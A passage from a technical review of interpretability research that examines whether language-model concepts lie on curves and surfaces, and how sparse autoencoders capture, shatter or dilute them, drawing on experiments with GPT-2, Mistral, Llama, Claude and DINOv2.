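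*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) had earlier distinguished detecting a concept from steering the model. It gave each atom two scores, based on the tokens that the atom's direction most promotes. The input score is high if the atom is active on those tokens, and the output score is high if strengthening the atom makes the model produce them. Atoms with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

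An atom's direction still helps predict how well it steers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that atoms close to the direction a linear classifier uses to detect a behaviour tend to steer about equally well. Choosing atoms only by how strongly their activity correlates with the behaviour did not produce the best results the method could achieve.

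### Does the network accept activations built from atoms?

If activations are only sums of independent features, adding up a suitable set of atoms should produce a realistic activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* by moving real activations in an early layer of GPT-2 small towards various targets in 100 small steps. After each step, they measured how far the final layer's activation had moved. The final layer's activation typically changes slowly at first and then jumps, and the jump comes sooner when the target is another real activation than when it is a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

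They built artificial targets from the atoms of an SAE. The simpler version replaced each active atom with another that fires about equally often and kept the coefficients. The structured version also reproduced the angles between the strongest atom and the others. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare when the jumps occurred. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it is 0 if they are identical.

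| Target | Average step of the jump | Difference from real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Structured sum of atoms | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Simple sum of atoms | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random point | 52.5 | 0.45 |

The evidence that the angles between active atoms matter is weak. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that they do, and that a "bag" of atoms is not enough, but their structured targets were also closer to the starting activations, which by itself makes the jump come earlier. When each step instead covered 1% of the distance to the target, the difference from real targets was 0.22 for structured sums, 0.27 for simple sums, 0.62 for random points, and 0.19 for sums of atoms chosen arbitrarily, without controlling for frequency or angle. GPT-2's response to real activations therefore resembles its response to sums of atoms more than its response to random points.

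A second test moved the artificial activations towards random points. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the final layer. The plateaus around structured sums were less pronounced, much like those around random points, and simple sums had the weakest plateaus. Replacing real activations with their SAE reconstructions explained very little of this difference, so it seems to come from the choice of atoms and coefficients.

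Even a dictionary of the network's true features might fail the plateau test. Real texts contain only certain combinations of features, and there is no reason to expect the network to be stable around a combination that never occurs, such as features for French, recipes, Python code and baseball all firing at once. Giglemiani and colleagues did not control for which atoms fire together. Building activations from combinations that do occur would help show whether a failure comes from the atoms or from how the experimenters combined them.

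## Evidence that some concepts form curves and surfaces

Even within a single concept, real activations may use only some combinations of directions. For example, two directions can describe any point in the plane containing the ring of weekdays, but most of those points don't correspond to a day.

### When a concept needs more than one direction

A concept that varies in several dimensions might still be a bundle of simpler ones, so we need a test for whether it can be split. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions. The first is that the parts are statistically independent:

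p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).

Their example is the latitude and longitude of places. The second condition is that the feature is a mixture, in which b stays constant for some inputs while a varies. Dog breed is a mixture if every breed has its own direction, because the labrador coordinate is zero for all other breeds. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition.

A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates (cos θ, sin θ) are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. They remain dependent however the circle is rotated. A circle isn't a mixture either, since a straight line crosses it at no more than two points.

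Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where mutual information is zero if the two are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a straight line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Graded scores are useful because the strict definition would count seven exact points on a circle as a mixture, since a line can pass through two of them and miss the other five.

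To look for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE atoms by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, they found circular arrangements of days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of two scores, but months fell to 105th when the scores were combined differently. Engels and colleagues found few other examples they could interpret, and they don't know whether the network has few or their method misses them.

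Activations could also fall between the seven or twelve points on the circles. In Mistral 7B, another open language model, the activation for "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and the one for "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday.

### How networks use the calendar circles

Engels and colleagues then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, about as many as by guessing, so a network can evidently have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

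The researchers tested the circle directly in Mistral and Llama. They trained a linear map from the top five principal components of the day's activation to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions across the plane in one layer of Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

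The SAE located this plane well. In layer 8 of Mistral, a circle fitted in the plane of the SAE's weekday atoms worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. It also worked two layers earlier, where the directly fitted circle failed.

Later layers can therefore read the day from the circle, but they need not do the arithmetic by moving around it, and in Llama 3.1 8B they apparently don't. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) searched for subspaces where copying values from one prompt to another changes the answer in a predictable way. They found that, at the last token, the layer 18 MLP combines the month with the number of months to add. They couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

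Layer 18 instead performs ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, the model gave the month they predicted about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. Copying from months into sums produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both stand for September, so it must have kept more than a position on a 12-month circle.

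The addition does use circles, but their periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) suit decimal numbers. The numbers 14 and 24 share a position on the circle with period 10 and lie opposite each other on the one with period 20. Feucht and colleagues traced this to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others cut it only to 86%. They studied one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models or tasks may use the calendar circles differently.

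### Counting characters on a curve

Line breaking is a better example of a network computing with a curve. Many emails and source files wrap their lines at a fixed width. To predict such text, a model has to track how full the current line is, even though it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) stud­ies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this.

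Gurnee and colleagues averaged a language model's activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Explaining 95% of the curve's variance takes six dimensions. A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't imply that the model stores the count along one direction. A count stored along a curve can also be a linear function of the activations, just as height is a linear function of position on a spiral staircase.

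Removing these dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the apparent count in a prompt whose last line had 42 characters. With μ_c as the average activation for count c, they replaced the activation a with

a − μ_42 + μ_c.

Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

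The curve makes it easier to compare the count with the line's width. An attention head applies a linear map to each of two activations and takes the inner product of the results. If the count i and the width k were each stored as a number on a line, the head could produce something like i × k, which grows with both and has no peak when they are nearly equal. If they are angles on a circle, the head can rotate one of them by a fixed angle δ and get

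cos(θ_k − θ_i − δ),

which is highest when the count is a particular distance short of the width.

The real curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work much like this. Before a head applied its linear maps, the directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count was almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width. Several heads do this with different offsets. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes the two.

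A curve also makes it easier for the model to tell nearby counts apart. Keeping 150 counts far enough apart on a line would require some very long activation vectors, but a curve that bends through several dimensions can separate them using vectors of similar length.

The shape may be less regular than a helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a model's character-count activations with an ideal helix and found an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. Removing the helix's three directions had little effect on line breaking for line widths in the shorter range, so the model may also have represented the count in other directions.

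### Straight and curved paths between concepts

Llama 3.1 8B appears to have curves for many other quantities. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that varied mainly in one quantity and applied PCA to the activations at layer 19. Ages, temperatures, days and colours formed smooth shapes. The colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, where hue varied around the bowl and lightness varied along another dimension.

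They then moved activations between the centres of two concepts, such as the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday. The model's output changed smoothly in tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code or describing a temperature in words. These directions clearly affect the output, but we would also expect a smooth change between neighbours if the concept lay on a straight line.

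In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer at layer 28 of the same model. They then steered the model between pairs of answers, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, probability tended to jump between days that aren't adjacent, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

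They also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities. The table gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along this curve, and a measure of how far steering moved the outputs away from the curve (lower is better).

| Concept | Correlation, curved | Correlation, straight | Departure, curved | Departure, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
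| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Some of the advantage of curved steering is built in, because the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which normally produce those answers. In a more informative reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to lie on the curve. For weekdays, the path they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight path. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24.

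These results are compatible with the addition that Feucht and colleagues found, because Wurgaft and colleagues studied activations ten layers later, where the answer's circle had already formed. Activations this close to the output may resemble the output probabilities because the model is about to compute those probabilities from them, so the match might not hold in earlier layers.

Straight steering can also distort how certain a model is. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's prediction from a bell curve centred on 300 towards one centred on 700. The prediction kept roughly its original width when steered along the curve of activations, but on the straight path it was much too spread out by the time its centre reached 500.

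### Why these shapes might arise

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose that distances along a curve correspond to distances in meaning. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance d between any two, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own activation of length one, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a function of the squared distance, g(d²). The squared distance between two such activations is then

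2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²,

because g(0) is 1. Every small step along the curve is therefore proportional to the step in meaning. Adding up the steps gives

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in meaning.

The straight-line distance between two far-apart values can be much shorter and need not follow this rule.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on the representations of years that Engels and colleagues had found in GPT-2. The years lay along the curve in nearly perfect order, but distances along the curve were not proportional to the number of years between them. The team then placed each year at log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out, and the distances became proportional, with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A model may well separate recent years more finely, but Modell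 and colleagues chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, and that freedom to choose makes the good fit weaker evidence for the theory.

They also suggest why a network would represent a concept along a curve when a line would be enough. Later layers read activations largely through linear maps, which can compute more functions of a value if it is stored on a curve. In the earlier example of three concepts at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, no ReLU atom could be active for the middle one alone. If the network instead stores each value z as (z, z²), the score 4z − z² is linear in the stored coordinates and equals 3, 4 and 3 for the three concepts, so a threshold of 3.5 isolates the middle one.

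Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace the shapes to the text that models learn from. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), they show that how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these associations, each row is then the previous row shifted by one place. Multiplying such a table by a wave that repeats a whole number of times per year returns the same wave, scaled up or down. The principal components of vectors whose inner products match the table are therefore waves. If x runs from −1 to 1 over the year, a month's coordinates are proportional to

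a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the faster waves add ripples. If the association falls off exponentially with distance, a_n² is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ sets the distance over which the association decays. With σ = 1, the second pair of waves has about a quarter of the first pair's variance, so a plot of the top two components shows a clean circle. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve.

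Karkada and colleagues prove this for word embeddings, simple vectors learned from which words occur near each other, and find similar shapes in large language models. When they deleted the associations between months from a table based on English Wikipedia, the embeddings still arranged the months in a circle (they left out "May", which has other meanings). The missing information can be recovered from other words, such as "ski", which occurs more often with "December" than with "August".

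Word embeddings don't do calendar arithmetic, so a circle can form without being useful for it. This would explain why GPT-2 has calendar circles but can't answer questions that require this arithmetic.

### What a PCA plot can't tell us

PCA can produce waves even when nothing in the data oscillates. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes these "phantom oscillations", which can arise whenever data vary smoothly over time or space. Each component has its own frequency, and the slowest waves explain the most variance, as in Karkada and colleagues' theory. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that such patterns can mislead, because PCA optimises particular statistics of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

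A network with a separate direction for each day of the week can still produce a circle in a PCA plot. Suppose the seven directions are perpendicular, and each day activates its own direction with strength 1 and those of the two neighbouring days with strength 0.5. The top two principal components then place the days on a perfect circle and capture 81% of the variance. The circle is a real pattern in the activations, but describing them as sums of seven one-dimensional features would be equally exact.

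The prompts can add to the problem. If an experimenter varies only the temperature, temperature will dominate the plot, even if it accounts for little of the variation in ordinary text and the network doesn't use it. We need interventions to rule this out. Researchers have intervened on the calendar circles in Mistral and Llama, the character-count curve in Claude, the Llama curves for letters and ages, and the Llama directions for temperature and colour. For the years in GPT-2, the only evidence is the shape and order of the points. The same is true of the loops that Modell and colleagues found for dates and colours in an OpenAI text-embedding model.

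### Sums of convex regions in an image model

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a geometry for all the activations of DINOv2, rather than for a single concept like the shapes so far. They trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 atoms, about eight of which were active per image patch, and it explained more than 88% of the variance. The atoms were less evenly spread than random directions, and a few positional atoms were active almost everywhere. Within a single image, the patches varied smoothly between a few extremes, even after they removed positional information.

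Fel and colleagues suggest that each activation is a sum of points from several convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The corners of each region are landmarks, such as "rabbit" among animals or "brown" among colours. The activation for an image patch showing a rabbit might combine one point each from regions for animals, position and depth. The effect of moving towards "rabbit" would then reach its maximum at the landmark, whereas a direction has no natural end.

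Attention offers a reason to expect this. The output of an attention head is a weighted average of vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so it lies in the convex hull of those vectors. A layer adds the outputs of its heads. If one head can produce any point between (0, 0) and (1, 0), and another any point between (0, 0) and (0, 1), their sums fill a square. However, the vectors being averaged change with every image, and the residual stream also contains the outputs of MLPs, so this argument doesn't establish that a network has one fixed set of landmarks.

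The experimental support is preliminary, and none of the tests involved intervening on the network. About ten landmarks per image reconstructed its patches at least as well as the SAE did, but those landmarks were fitted to each image, while the SAE had to work for all images. Fel and colleagues also found that straight lines between activations left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. This appears to conflict with the theory, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex and should contain those straight lines. They interpret the result as movement along the faces of the regions. It could also be consistent with the theory if only a few regions contribute to each activation.

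Even if the proposal is right, the final activations alone don't determine the regions. A regular hexagon, for instance, is both the sum of two opposite triangles and the sum of three line segments. Fel and colleagues suggest using the outputs of individual attention heads to decide between such alternatives.

### What the linear view keeps and gives up

A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that a ring still lies in a plane. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular directions in that plane, every day is a sum of the two:

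h = cos θ · w₁ + sin θ · w₂.

Engels and colleagues separate the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that every feature is one-dimensional and that activations are sparse sums of features. They dispute only the first. In their version, an activation is a sum of low-dimensional features, each in its own subspace, with the subspaces nearly perpendicular to one another.

The evidence supports the second claim. Patching one plane changes the day the model outputs, and the attention heads that compare line lengths use linear maps to rotate the curves. The subspaces are also small, with six dimensions for 150 character counts. This makes the finding substantive, since any finite set of activations fits in some linear subspace.

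But under this reply, each feature no longer corresponds to one direction. With Monday at an angle of zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate along w₁, so w₁ alone doesn't identify the day. The squares of the two coordinates must also add up to one, and a list of directions doesn't include this constraint. This matters for steering, because if we start at Monday and add more and more of w₂, the activation moves ever further from the ring. Its angle approaches 90 degrees but never reaches it, so we can't get to Thursday at 154 degrees.

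## How a sparse autoencoder divides a curved concept among many features

A ring fits in a plane, but an SAE trained on it may spread it over dozens of atoms, each responding to only one part of the ring.

### A ring built from straight pieces

Suppose that activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that a dictionary has N atoms pointing at evenly spaced places on it. If only one atom may be active at a time, the nearest one does best. An activation at an angle φ from that atom gets a coefficient of cos φ and leaves a squared error of sin²φ. Averaging over the circle gives

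explained variance = 1/2 + (N/4π) sin(2π/N),

which is about 82% for N = 4, 95% for N = 8 and 98.7% for N = 16.

No atom represents the circle. With eight atoms, each covers an arc of 45 degrees, and its coefficient depends on how far the activation is from the middle of the arc but not on which side it lies. Each reconstruction is a multiple of a single atom, between 0.92 and 1 times its length, so the reconstructions form eight short radial segments with wide gaps between them rather than a circle.

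Four atoms pointing along the positive and negative axes reconstruct the circle exactly if two can be active at once. For example, the activation at 150 degrees is about 0.87 times (−1, 0) plus 0.5 times (0, 1). Two atoms would be enough if coefficients could be negative.

However, an L1 penalty favors a larger dictionary even when four atoms already reconstruct every point exactly. The coefficients of the four-atom solution add up to 1.27 on average. With eight evenly spaced atoms, the two nearest to each point also reconstruct it exactly, and their coefficients add up to only 1.05 on average. With 16 atoms, the average sum is 1.01. A ReLU encoder can produce these codes exactly only in the four-atom case, but it can approximate the others.

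Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on a circle. As they added atoms, each atom became active on a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. The loss levelled off only after they had added dozens of atoms.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a more general version. They assume that activations cover a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace, and that the dictionary already has d perpendicular atoms spanning that subspace. Adding any other direction from the subspace then lowers the loss if λ is below t/√d. The proof uses the best possible codes rather than those of a trained encoder, and it doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

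### Capture, shattering and dilution

Real activations contain many concepts at once. Bhalla and colleagues therefore model an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ f_i(m_i), summed over the few concepts i that are present.

Here m_i is a position on the manifold for concept i, and f_i places that manifold in activation space. The activation for a warm Tuesday might be the sum of a point on a temperature curve and a point on the weekday ring. If every manifold is a ray starting at zero, the model becomes the linear representation hypothesis. The team uses the model to define what an SAE should find, but doesn't claim that networks fit it exactly.

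Each manifold has an intrinsic dimension, which is the number of values needed to specify a position on it, and an embedding dimension, k, which is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle and a helix both have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the circle's embedding dimension is 2 and the helix's is 3.

An SAE captures a manifold with precision ε if there is one fixed group G of at most k atoms such that

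‖x − Σ z_i(x) d_i‖ ≤ ε for every x on the manifold,

where the sum includes only atoms in G. The same few atoms must therefore account for the whole shape. The alternative is tiling, in which different atoms cover different regions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In shattering, the regions hardly overlap, as with one active atom on the circle. In dilution, several atoms are active at every point and the active sets overlap heavily, but no group as small as k accounts for the manifold.

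The limit of k atoms is slightly too strict for SAEs. A ring centered on zero needs at least three atoms when coefficients can't be negative, and the solution with atoms along the axes uses four. The decoder's constant offset could shift the ring so that two atoms were enough, but this would disturb every activation that lacks the concept. A group of up to about 2k atoms therefore doesn't indicate that the SAE has broken up the concept.

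Bhalla and colleagues also prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. The dictionary must contain k atoms that span exactly the manifold's subspace, and no two atoms in the whole dictionary may have an inner product of μ or more in absolute value, where

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

If the SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is also small, an idealized decoder captures the manifold with an error of similar size. The limit on inner products is 1/3 for a ring and 1/11 for a six-dimensional curve like the one for character counts.

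The theorem assumes that the right atoms are already in the dictionary, so it doesn't show that training would find them. Its proof also replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, which chooses atoms one at a time. Finally, the condition on inner products rules out pairs of opposite atoms, whose inner product is −1, but the four-atom solution for the circle uses such pairs and real dictionaries often contain them.

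SpaDE, the distance-based design from earlier, has a different problem. It reconstructs each activation as a weighted average of prototypes, so each prototype has to represent everything in the activation at once. If seven weekdays can occur with any of ten colors, and the two concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces, exact reconstruction takes 70 prototypes, one for each combination. Ordinary atoms can be added together, so 17 would be enough. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such prototypes can't lie close to the weekday ring if the color part of the activation is never near zero. This confirms that SpaDE's good results on mutually exclusive concepts don't carry over to mixtures.

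### How many atoms a concept can require

Dalili and Mahdavi give a lower bound on the number of atoms for a concept whose activations have length t and occupy a d-dimensional subspace. If at most k atoms may be active for the concept, with k less than d, then keeping every error below ε requires

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

atoms, where C doesn't depend on ε. (In this formula k is the number of active atoms, as in TopK, and d is the dimension of the subspace.)

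The proof compares areas on a sphere. Any group of k atoms can reconstruct only the points near its span, and these points form a strip that covers at most about (ε/t)^(d−k) of the sphere. N atoms form roughly N^k such groups, so roughly N^k strips must together cover the concept. Solving for N gives the bound.

For the circle with one active atom, the exponent is 1. Keeping every error below 0.1 takes 32 evenly spaced atoms, and keeping every error below 0.01 takes 315. For a concept that fills a six-dimensional sphere, two active atoms give an exponent of 2, so an error one tenth as large requires about 100 times as many atoms. Once the number of active atoms k reaches the subspace's dimension d, d atoms can reconstruct every point exactly because they can span the subspace. If the coefficients must be non-negative, 2d atoms along the axes are enough.

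The bound applies only if the concept fills at least a patch of the sphere in its subspace. A circle does this in its plane, but the character-count curve, a thin curve winding through six dimensions, does not. A dictionary can follow such a curve with one atom active at a time, using a number of atoms roughly proportional to the curve's length divided by the permitted error.

Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK SAEs on synthetic activations with known subspaces. They counted the atoms needed to supply 90% of the squared length of the reconstruction within each subspace. For 16-dimensional concepts, this took 31.8 atoms at an L0 of 64 active atoms but 646.8 at an L0 of 32. For four-dimensional concepts, it took about eight at both settings. Both 31.8 and eight are about two atoms per dimension, as we would expect if each axis had one atom for its positive direction and one for its negative direction.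 So TopK SAEs can find compact solutions, at least when the data is simple and enough atoms can be active.

The bound can't fully explain why real SAEs divide concepts. An SAE must represent everything in the input with its active atoms, but with an L0 of 64 or more, it can use two or three of them for a weekday. Any division that remains must come partly from the training objective, imperfect training or other concepts in the activation.

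### A benchmark with 48 known shapes

To see which solutions SAEs learn, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed them in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. They rescaled the shapes to the same average size so that large ones wouldn't dominate training. Each activation was the sum of points from four shapes, with almost no noise.

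They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million such activations, using nine values of k from 3 to 25. For each shape, they chose the few atoms that best explained its true contribution, set all other coefficients to zero and measured how well the chosen atoms reproduced the contribution. This score, restricted R², is near 1 if a small group of atoms is enough to reproduce it. They also counted how many atoms were active for at least 10% of a shape's points, and measured how widely each atom's activity was spread over the shape.

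When k, the number of active atoms, was too low, the SAEs had to break up the shapes (shattering). As k increased, they captured the shapes, but when it was too high, redundant atoms were active at every point (dilution). This suggests that sparsity determines how an SAE represents a curve, and that no single value of k suits concepts with different numbers of dimensions.

The best value of k is less clear. Restricted R² peaked near k = 4, which is also the number of shapes in each activation. But the shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so fully reconstructing four of them should take ten or eleven active atoms. At k = 4, each shape gets only one atom on average, too few to describe a position in a plane. The groups of atoms were most distinct at a k of about 8 to 16, which is closer to this estimate.

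The benchmark is also easier than a real network in that it has no superposition by the team's definition, which requires the shapes' embedding dimensions to add up to more than the number of dimensions available. The total for the 48 shapes is about 126, just under the 128 available. Their random subspaces do overlap, but far less than they would if a network had to represent thousands of concepts in the same space.

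Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tried a similar test with 128 shapes. They matched each shape with the SAE atom whose activity correlated most with it. On average, that atom explained only 36% of the variance in the shape's contribution, even though half of the shapes were straight line segments.

### Dilution in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where they had found curves for several concepts, including weekdays, years, ages, temperatures, colors and sentence length. They used five designs (L1-penalized ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and trained on 500 million tokens of text. Of the 25 SAEs, they kept the 16 that explained more than 85% of the variance.

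For each concept, they again added atoms one at a time, choosing whichever explained the most remaining variance. The score kept rising until the number of atoms was well above the concept's own number of dimensions, then levelled off. The team concludes that these SAEs dilute concepts across many partly redundant atoms. But the published curve averages over concepts and SAE designs, so some SAEs may have captured some concepts well.

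The test is also harder to interpret in Llama than in synthetic data, where the team knew each shape's exact contribution. A large group of atoms could mean that an SAE has divided one concept, or that the activations contain several related concepts. The weekday prompts, for example, also varied the time of day, so some of the extra atoms may represent the time.

Plots of individual atoms give more direct evidence of tiling. On the plane of the weekday ring, different atoms dominated near different days. The TopK SAE separated these regions by angle, while the L1-penalized SAE separated them by straight lines, as Hindupur and colleagues' theory predicts. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the team works, gives an example from the temperature curve. An atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end and an atom for extreme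 heat at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither mentions temperature as a scale.

In most SAEs, some atoms carried information about the decade of a calendar year, and others responded to years ending in the same digit. Bhalla and colleagues compare smooth, overlapping atom responses to those of brain cells that each respond most strongly to one direction or place. But a last-digit atom responds to years spread along the whole curve rather than in one region. The last digit may be a feature in its own right, since Feucht and colleagues found that the same model uses circles with a period of ten when it adds numbers.

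Other models show a similar division. Dalili and Mahdavi examined an SAE for Mistral 7B, which represents the months as a ring. They selected 77 atoms that responded to the names of months, and the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the group's activity on those names. The SAE therefore seems to use many more atoms than the two or four that could represent a ring, although some of the 77 may represent other properties of the words.

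### Finding the atoms that belong together

If an SAE divides a concept among many atoms, researchers have to find the whole group before they can see the concept's shape. Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles in GPT-2 by grouping atoms with similar directions, but this method can fail. In the four-atom solution to the circle example, neighboring atoms are perpendicular and opposite ones have a cosine similarity of −1, so grouping by similar direction would not put them together.

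Bhalla and colleagues instead group atoms by when they are active. Simply counting how often two atoms fire together doesn't work well, because atoms that are active almost everywhere fire together with everything. Two unrelated concepts may also occur in the same texts. The team therefore uses an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each atom a has a state s_a, which is 1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and the probability of a whole pattern of states is proportional to

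exp(Σ J_ab s_a s_b + Σ h_a s_a),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of atoms. The number h_a accounts for how often atom a is active overall. The coupling J_ab is positive if two atoms tend to be active together, given the states of all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. It is zero if neither provides any further information about the other.

With only two atoms, the coupling is

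J = ¼ ln[P(both) P(neither) / (P(only a) P(only b))].

Two unrelated atoms that are each active on 90% of inputs fire together on 81% of inputs, but J is 0. If two atoms are each active on 10% of inputs, J is 0.71 when they fire together on 5% of inputs and −0.63 when they fire together on only 0.1%.

The couplings between a concept's atoms are positive in capture, where the atoms tend to fire together, and negative in shattering, where only one fires at a time. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The method therefore groups atoms by the absolute value of J, then uses PCA to check whether the codes within each group vary in only a few dimensions.

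The signs can still mislead. The exact four-atom solution for a circle also has mixed couplings, because neighboring atoms are active together and opposite ones never are. Strong negative couplings don't prove that there is a curve either, because atoms for different dog breeds would exclude each other even if each breed had its own unrelated direction. Identifying a curve therefore depends heavily on the PCA check.

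Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine atoms, three each for colors, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while decoder cosine and the correlation between coefficients did not. But the probability that one atom is active given that another is active worked about as well as the Ising couplings and is much simpler to calculate. Nine atoms are too few to tell how either measure would perform on a whole dictionary.

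The full method, applied to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 atoms, recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias. It also found a group the team had not looked for, which seems to represent how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. The steering experiments didn't include this concept, so there is no evidence yet that the network uses it.

The team got the best displays of the shape of weekdays or colors by projecting activations onto the subspace spanned by a group's atoms. Using the atoms' coefficients as coordinates worked less well. So the atoms can span the right subspace even when their coefficients distort the arrangement of activations within it.

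Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping "a workaround, not a solution". Many atoms respond to several parts of a concept or to several concepts, which blurs the pattern of couplings. Groups are hardest to separate under dilution, which is the case they found in Llama. Goodfire says that grouping atoms after training is probably not the most efficient approach.

Other results support this caution. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried Ising-style grouping and similar methods on image models "without great success". On their artificial shapes, two other methods based on firing patterns raised the variance explained from 36% to 60% and 65%. When some shapes tended to occur together, those figures fell to 41% and 59%, because the methods could mistake two concepts for one. *Beyond a Bag of Features* found that adding an adjective to a noun can turn off many of the atoms that the noun activates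 on its own, so a group found in one set of texts may not be the group active in another.

### Whether common curves crowd out rare features

Every atom that an SAE spends on one part of a curve is unavailable for another concept. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of allocating a fixed number of atoms, N. If concept i occurs with frequency p_i, and n_i atoms reduce the loss on it to L_i(n_i), the best allocation makes

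Σ p_i L_i(n_i)

as small as possible, with the n_i adding up to N. The model assumes that each atom belongs to only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces.

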